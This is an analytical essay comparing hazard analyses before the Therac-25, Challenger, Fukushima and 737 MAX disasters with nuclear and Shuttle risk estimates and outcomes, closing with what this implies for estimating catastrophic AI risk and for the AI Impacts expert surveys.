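In her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reported that she had spent 30 years taking part in software accident investigations or reading their reports. In every case, she wrote, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. Her sample contains only accidents, so it doesn't show how many such assessments were right.

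### Challenger: a known hazard that NASA kept accepting

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In its report that June, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where hot gas had escaped past two rubber seals called O-rings.

NASA's engineers had found this hazard years earlier. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected ignition pressure to tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed, and in the first he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo.

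In 1980 NASA put the Shuttle's booster joint on its list of critical items and classified it as having a backup, the second O-ring. In the same entry, NASA noted that the second ring might not seal once the pressure had passed 40% of its expected maximum. Hot gas burned into an O-ring on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reclassified the joint as having no backup, meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle, but the Shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

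By July 1985, gas had got past the first O-ring in a space shuttle booster and damaged the second. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. He testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

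NASA's managers justified flying by claiming that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. On one earlier flight the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. He wrote that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried easily, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The O-rings were not supposed to burn, and because nobody understood why they burned more on some flights than on others, nobody could rule out a burn three times deeper on the next flight.

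The managers also had a mathematical model of the burning, but it relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some of the data points were twice the value the curve predicted, and others were half. Feynman thought this scatter alone made it quite possible for a burn to be twice as deep as predicted.

The night before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and that flight had the worst leak past an O-ring. Thiokol's engineers raised the matter in a telephone conference with NASA. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager for the Shuttle at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed answers. Reinartz told the Presidential Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to higher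 levels.

In a second conference that evening, Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol asked for a break. One of its senior managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its advice, though its engineers still disagreed. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the engineers had been discussing the seals' behaviour in the cold for years.

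The engineers' case was weaker that night than it looks now. A leak had also occurred on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. Afterwards the Presidential Commission drew two graphs. The first included only flights with damaged O-rings, and temperature seemed to make little difference. The second added the undamaged flights and showed that every launch below 61°F had damaged O-rings, compared with four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. NASA and Thiokol both had the data to draw the second graph.

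### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They said they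 preferred engineering judgement to statistics, but the engineers judged the risk to be a thousand times higher than the officials did.

Estimates of the main engines' chance of failure varied almost as much. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, and the known but unsolved problems would add to the risk.

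NASA lost Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22

At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.00025, so a loss by then was nearly 900 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the managers' estimate. Later recalculations put the risk of the early flights even higher than the engineers had.

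Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their number to assure the government of success and keep the funding, or may have believed it because they so rarely heard from their own engineers. The five tests can't show which explanation is right, but independence would have helped in either case.

Feynman found that one part of the Shuttle programme, the flight software, did have independent checks. A separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it discovered as serious even though no flight had been in danger. Feynman rated this work "of the highest quality", but noted that management had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

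### Fukushima: a higher wave, referred for further study

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and knocked out nearly all the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), concluded after an internal inquiry that the disaster was mainly due to the size of the wave, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Commission investigating Fukushima concludes accident was “man-made” disaster* (2012).

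Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own independent commission, NAIIC, which called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. Physics Today's *Fukushima deemed manmade disaster by Japanese panel* (2012) reports that the commission interviewed more than 1,000 people. The commission also thought TEPCO had been too quick to blame the tsunami and had ignored possible earthquake damage, a point that Japan's new nuclear regulator later disputed.

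When TEPCO applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. That estimate relied on a few decades of measurements, which are a poor guide to an event that might happen once in several centuries. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009, using newer methods from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around the worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above the sea, and most of their emergency generators and electrical switchgear were in basements.

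Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated the effect on the plant by modelling an 1896 earthquake as if it had struck further south. They got a wave of up to 15.7 metres, about the height of the tsunami that hit the plant in 2011.

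The engineers took their result to Sakae Muto, a senior TEPCO executive, in June 2008. In July he decided to ask the society of civil engineers for further study instead of starting work on defences. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Geologists had been studying sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland. In 2009 one of them asked at a regulator's meeting why TEPCO had not taken that tsunami into account.

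NAIIC found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes NAIIC's judgement that they had many chances to act but "deliberately postponed decisions" or made the choices that suited them. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) cites the commission's finding of "collusion" between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it was a poor source of independent criticism.

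TEPCO's executives said in their defence that the 2008 figure was a trial calculation, that experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, and that asking for a second opinion was reasonable. Japanese criminal courts acquitted them. In a separate civil case in 2022, Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the majority held that a sea wall designed for the 2008 wave would probably not have kept the water out. The real earthquake was much larger than the predicted one, and the wave came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the plant could have had watertight rooms for its electrical equipment as well as a sea wall.

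The courts were deciding whether particular people or the state were legally responsible. A hazard analysis has a lower threshold for action. TEPCO didn't need to believe a 15.7-metre wave was likely to protect a few generators and switchboards against it, which would have cost far less than building a wall. Instead, the plant kept running while the study TEPCO had commissioned was under way, and the wave came before the study was finished. Further study is cautious only if the dangerous activity stops, or gets temporary protection, while the study goes on.

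### Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating that depended on quick pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Three investigations examined how Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and a joint review by aviation authorities from several countries reported in 2019, and the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020.

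Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

American rules grade a failure by its consequences. A "major" failure makes the crew's work harder and may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed the software to depend on a single sensor.

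The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's analysts therefore knew that a few seconds' delay could turn a failure the rules allowed into one that they did not allow to depend on a single sensor.

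The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement by itself. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with. Few pilots could have recognised MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

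Boeing had also changed MCAS late in the design. The original version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed the requirement for a second kind of measurement before it could act. The joint review found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among separate groups, so few people there could see how the system had changed. Its members thought FAA staff would probably have examined MCAS much more closely if they had known the details.

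The analysis was also not independent. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees who act on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had seen possible undue pressure. Boeing also had a large financial incentive to play down MCAS. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and a prominent new flight-control system would have made that requirement more likely.

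In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came three months later. There was a case for letting it fly, since the estimate averaged about one crash every three years, Boeing expected the fix within months, and the FAA had reminded pilots how to respond. But the reminder relied on the same assumption about pilots that the first crash had called into question.

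### Normalisation of deviance and normal accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation notice something that departs from what they expect, examine it and decide that the risk is acceptable. When nothing bad happens, they come to expect it. When a somewhat larger departure appears, they compare it with the new baseline and accept that too. After enough rounds, they see a condition that would alarm an outsider as routine.

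Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, contrary to the common view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The waivers were the official way to accept a documented risk, and the engineers who later opposed the launch had agreed to earlier flights despite O-ring damage. This matters for the charge of recklessness because people can make a very dangerous decision without anyone feeling that they are gambling, though it doesn't settle whether the people involved should have known better.

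Every large organisation puts up with some anomalies, and most never cause a disaster. Feynman's argument about the O-rings suggests a way to tell which ones are safe to accept. Engineers can work out how bad an anomaly could get if they understand why the part behaves unexpectedly. Without that understanding, they can't use a run of successful flights to rule out a worse failure later.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, offered a more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after Three Mile Island. It applies to systems that are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. In such a system, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called these accidents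 "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device brings new interactions. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Vaughan built her theory on the Challenger accident, so the accident fits it closely. It fits Perrow's theory badly because one joint failed in a way that engineers had described nine years earlier.

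The Therac-25 comes closest to Perrow's description. A harmless typing correction, a magnet delay and an overwhelmed detector combined faster than anyone could have reacted. According to Leveson and Turner, FDA official Ed Miller doubted that testing would ever find all errors that depend on such precise timing. But the deaths were avoidable even if the programming error was not, because a simple circuit in the Therac-20 made the same error harmless. Vaughan's theory describes the hospitals better than the manufacturer, AECL. Operators had grown used to constant malfunctions, as many as 40 a day at one clinic, while AECL denied that overdoses were happening rather than deciding they were acceptable.

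Once the water reached Fukushima, the plant behaved as Perrow would predict. Hydrogen from one damaged reactor flowed through shared ducts into another reactor's building, which exploded even though that reactor held no fuel. But the decisions that led to the flood fit neither theory. TEPCO had a specific warning and put off acting on it. It hadn't grown used to ever larger tsunamis, and the danger of water in a basement was easy to understand.

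The 737 MAX doesn't fit well either. The competing cockpit alarms were the kind of confusing interaction that interested Perrow, but the sequence began with a single faulty sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to that failure. Boeing also had no long series of incidents to get used to before the first crash. The problems were an untested assumption about pilots and a late change that too few people reviewed as a whole.

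Perrow's theory is difficult to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. The US Navy's submarines are a reason to doubt its strongest form. They are complex, carry nuclear reactors and leave little room for error. Before 1963 the Navy lost about one every three years. Leveson reports that it then set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE and lost no submarine in the programme over the next 54 years. SUBSAFE's managers are not allowed to justify a decision by estimating the probability of future events. They accept only facts verifiable by observation, measurement or test. Other things changed over those years, but the record suggests that an organisation can run a dangerous, tightly coupled system for decades without such a loss if it enforces its safety rules even when that means keeping a vessel in port.

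### The four cases against the five tests

| Test | Therac-25 | Challenger | Fukushima | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the search systematic? | No. The fault tree left out programming errors. | Largely. NASA had listed the joint as a critical item. | Partly. TEPCO modelled the higher wave, but only in 2008. | Partly. Boeing studied MCAS failures without the alarms that would accompany them. |
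| Were the probabilities grounded? | No. AECL gave no basis for them. | The managers' figure was not. The range safety officer's came from flight records. | No. The original design height came from a few decades of records. | No. The hazard rating assumed a four-second response. |
| Was the analyst independent? | No. | No for the boosters, yes for the flight software. | No. The regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. | Mostly not. Boeing staff did much of the FAA's work. |
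| Could the result stop deployment? | No. The machine was already on sale. | On paper. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times. | The regulator had the power, but TEPCO did not give it the 2008 figure until 2011. | On paper. The FAA could refuse approval, but it lacked a full picture of MCAS. |
| Did new evidence reopen it? | Only after repeated overdoses and pressure from users and regulators. | Yes, but each review ended in accepting the damage. | TEPCO sent the question for further study and kept the plant running. | Yes, after the first crash, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. |

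## How often risk estimates and warnings have been wrong

Finding out how often hazard analyses fall short requires starting with the forecasts, including those for machines that never hurt anyone, and comparing them with what happened.

### Selection and hindsight

Suppose companies deploy 1,000 technologies, each after a hazard analysis. In 900 cases the analysis is sound and the chance of a disaster is 1%. In the other 100, the analysts have missed something important and the chance is 20%. On average:

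Disasters after a sound analysis: 900 × 0.01 = 9

Disasters after a flawed analysis: 100 × 0.20 = 20

Someone who studies only the 29 disasters will find a flawed analysis behind 20 of them, or 69%, although only 10% of all the analyses were flawed. This is selection bias, a distortion caused by how the cases were collected. The list of disasters also leaves out the 80 flawed analyses that did no harm, so it can't show how much the flaw matters. The list would look the same if 69% of all 1,000 analyses had the flaw and it made no difference to safety.

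Hindsight bias distorts how people interpret the cases they have. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His subjects read about obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than other subjects did, even when it was false, and most didn't notice that being told had affected their judgement.

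Accident investigators can make the same mistake with warnings. Suppose engineers on a large programme write 200 memos, each about a different part that might fail, and each memo has a 1% chance of being right. On average, two of the feared accidents will happen. Investigators will find a clear warning before each one, but the other 198 warnings will have come to nothing. The warnings about Challenger's O-rings and Fukushima's sea defences were better than these imaginary memos because tests or calculations supported them. Still, to judge the managers who set them aside fairly, investigators would need to know how many equally good warnings had proved groundless, and they rarely count those.

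### Reactor meltdowns, predicted and observed

Nuclear power allows a better test, because experts estimated the chance of a meltdown early on and the world's reactors have since run for thousands of years in total.

The first estimates of reactor accident risk were expert opinions. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about the likelihood of an accident that might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

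The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated reactor risk with a calculation instead of a poll. About 60 people spent three years on it, using fault trees and event trees to work out how a reactor's core might melt. They put the probability of a melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and thought this could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of possible accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. In the executive summary, they wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths as a meteor was to kill that many people in an American city.

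American reactors of the types studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record was too short to confirm so low an estimate, which therefore depended on calculation. If the chance of a meltdown is p per reactor-year, the chance of none in 200 reactor-years is (1 − p)^200, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 1 in 67. The record was therefore compatible with a risk 300 times higher than the estimate.

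In 1977 the NRC asked a group of scientists, some of them critics of the study and some defenders, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but found much wrong with its use. One of their examples concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if failures are independent, three neighbouring rods all fail once in a trillion. A more pessimistic model assumes that 1% of single failures disable all three, which raises the chance to one in a million. The study's team took the geometric mean of the two results:

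√(10^−12 × 10^−6) = 10^−9

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10^−7, 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer one kind of average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They estimated from operating records that a reactor's whole shutdown system was four to five times as likely to fail when needed as the study had estimated.

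The reviewers could not say whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, and the reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. But the team had also used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulators and had given no credit for operators improvising in an emergency, as operators had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers were sure only that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

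In January 1979, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable (NRC, 1979). Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The nuclear industry thought the study had erred in the other direction. A report for the Electric Power Research Institute, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, though its error range was 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with reactor experience and concluded that it could not be too low. Nobody had yet looked inside the Three Mile Island reactor, where about half the core turned out to have melted.

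A longer record has since favoured the critics. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents at commercial plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, since three reactors melted at Fukushima. The rate depends a good deal on what one counts:

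| What is counted | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Five melted reactors in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 | 7 to 10 times higher |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times higher |
| Fukushima alone, as the only accident from a known risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times higher |

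Counting each melted reactor is the right way to measure risk per reactor, but the three at Fukushima had a single cause, so they are weaker evidence than three separate accidents would be. Chernobyl should arguably be left out, because the study covered only the reactor types then common in the United States. Counting Fukushima once and excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, or roughly 1 in 7,000.

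The last row of the table is the most favourable to the study. Benjamin and colleagues argue that its team came close to the right answer for the risks they knew about. At Three Mile Island the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the team had left out of the relevant calculation, and at Chernobyl operators made errors of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. But classifying Fukushima as a known risk is generous, because its operator had badly underestimated the waves. People living near a reactor are also exposed to the risks that analysts didn't think of.

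The estimate was probably too low, but bad luck can't be ruled out. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. However, the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is just inside the study's error range, which went up to 1 in 4,000.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) makes the stronger claim that statistical studies have almost universally found that this kind of analysis "dramatically" underestimates the risk of accidents. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* describes a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that includes fires, steam leaks and corroded pumps. Such events can't be compared directly with a forecast of core melts.

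The study was more useful for identifying the most important hazards. Its team had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to the risk, and in September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was giving both too little attention. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because analysts might still be missing something.

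### The Shuttle's risk, recalculated

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 loss in 68 flights. But the risk per flight changed greatly over time because NASA kept modifying the vehicle.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. A newspaper report reposted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 at the end. Benjamin and colleagues, citing the same analysis, give 1 in 12 for the first flight. By these figures, the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of around 10,000 for the early flights, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was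 too low by a factor of around ten.

The recalculated figures may be somewhat too high, since the people who built the model knew what had destroyed two Shuttles. At the rates in the newspaper report, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in the first 25 flights:

9 × 1/9 + 16 × 1/10 = 2.6

It lost one. The chance of losing one or none at those rates is about 25%, so the record is consistent with the new figures but doesn't confirm them.

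Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate what NASA could have calculated at the time from what it learned later. They replaced the model's probabilities for the two fatal types of failure with values that assumed neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. If the full risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50, still 2,000 times the managers' estimate.

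John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said of its early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". This is only partly true. Benjamin and colleagues list one early analysis that put the risk at 1 in 35, but another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and it is easy to choose between them in hindsight. However, the record of earlier rockets was available to everyone, and it suggested that the risk was closer to 1 in 35.

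The Shuttle's risk both fell and rose as NASA gained experience flying it. Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. It later rose by about 80% after NASA, following a safety regulator's directive, stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the vehicle, and such a strike destroyed Columbia.

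### False alarms and the cost of caution

The change to the foam was a precaution against one hazard that made another worse. Caution can also be wasted on a hazard that doesn't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a false alarm and found 88. They then checked whether a government had acted to prevent harm and whether later evidence had shown the action to be unnecessary.

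Only four of the 88 cases passed both checks. In one, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine. The other three were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a maize disease. Most of the remaining 84 involved a real risk, an unsettled scientific question, an alarm that had led to no regulation, or a trade-off between risks. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that were wrongly ignored, and that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

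The review refutes some of the critics of regulation, because most of their favourite examples did not hold up. But its count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases is not the rate of unnecessary precautions, since all 88 were alleged false alarms and nobody knows how many precautions governments took in total. A search for famous disputes also can't find useful products that companies abandoned before anyone had heard of them. Four is a minimum, because some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms.

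Leaving out trade-offs matters more, because a precaution against a real hazard can still do more harm than good. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to phase out the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to model how each would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the additional air pollution and estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths.

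Those deaths can be compared with the risk that Germany avoided. At the worldwide rate of one core-melt accident in 5,000 reactor-years, eight reactors would have one about every 625 years. For such accidents to kill as many people as the extra pollution, each would have to cause:

1,100 × 625 = 687,500 deaths

No reactor accident has come close to that. The comparison leaves out evacuations and contaminated land, which accounted for much of the damage at Fukushima. The pollution deaths are also estimated with a statistical model, because death certificates don't list coal plants as a cause. A defender of the phase-out could argue, too, that it helped Germany build wind and solar power sooner. Correcting for all this might shrink the gap, but the corrections would have to be very large to close it.

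A precaution that proves unnecessary may still have been sensible at the time. The officials who ordered the swine flu vaccine knew that a new virus had killed an army recruit, and they remembered the 1918 pandemic. Calling them foolish because the pandemic didn't come would be hindsight bias, as would calling managers reckless just because their machines later failed.

### When there is no accident record

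For a technology that, unlike reactors and rockets, is too new to have a history of failure, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk for whatever the analysts have missed. They estimated this margin mainly from how often rockets failed when they were new. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed very quickly, were at first about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied. The American Atlas was about three times as likely. The Delta had almost no hidden risk, because its designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

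They recommend roughly doubling the calculated risk for a new system that uses familiar technology and is built without much time pressure by an organisation that puts safety first. They recommend multiplying it by about five if the technology is new, the schedule is tight and cost matters at least as much as safety, and by ten in extreme cases. Each category depends heavily on the record of one rocket programme, so the multipliers are rules of thumb.

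Frontier AI would probably belong in one of the higher categories, since developers are building something new, quickly and in competition with each other. But the method needs a calculated risk to start from, and as Carlucci and colleagues argue, nobody can yet calculate the probability of losing control of an AI system. Multiplying an unknown probability by five can't establish how large the risk is, or that it is high. If a developer published a calculated probability, the history of reactors and rockets would be a reason to raise it several times, and to give little weight to any figure as low as one in a million. A figure based on management's confidence, like the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, could be too low by far more than a factor of ten.

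A period without accidents would be only weak evidence of safety. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is the calculation behind the 1 in 67 figure for reactors. After a thousand safe deployments, the risk could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 330 per deployment. Even this assumes that the next deployment resembles the earlier ones. Lewis and colleagues doubted whether the US Navy's 2,000 reactor-years of safe operation applied to commercial plants, which were at least the same general kind of machine. Experience with today's AI models may likewise be a poor guide to the risks of much more capable ones.

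Saccharin was safer than regulators feared, and the Space Shuttle was more dangerous than its managers claimed. Neither fact bears on whether a particular argument about AI is sound, which can be judged only by examining the argument itself.

In the rocket records, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found and fixed the cause of each failure. To prevent an existential catastrophe, engineers would have to learn from smaller failures, which would help only if they had similar causes to the catastrophe.

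## Estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe

Researchers can't calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, so they have asked people to estimate it. People in the AI field informally call such an estimate "p(doom)". Published estimates range from well under 1% to 99.99%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they have been answering different questions. Some estimate the probability that everyone dies, others the probability that a tenth of humanity dies, and several give no date by which this would happen.

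### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in 2023 her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading conferences and journals. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents received $50.

The main question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace's team randomly assigned each respondent to this version or one of two narrower ones, one limited to catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI and the other limited to the next 100 years.

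Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results of the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, though respondents had completed it in December 2024. The table compares the two editions. Its figures for the newer one come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
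|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 entered the analysis |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three versions combined |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if nearly half already say 10% or more, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Even the newer answers predate the AI incidents of 2026. Portfolio notes that researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences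 from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

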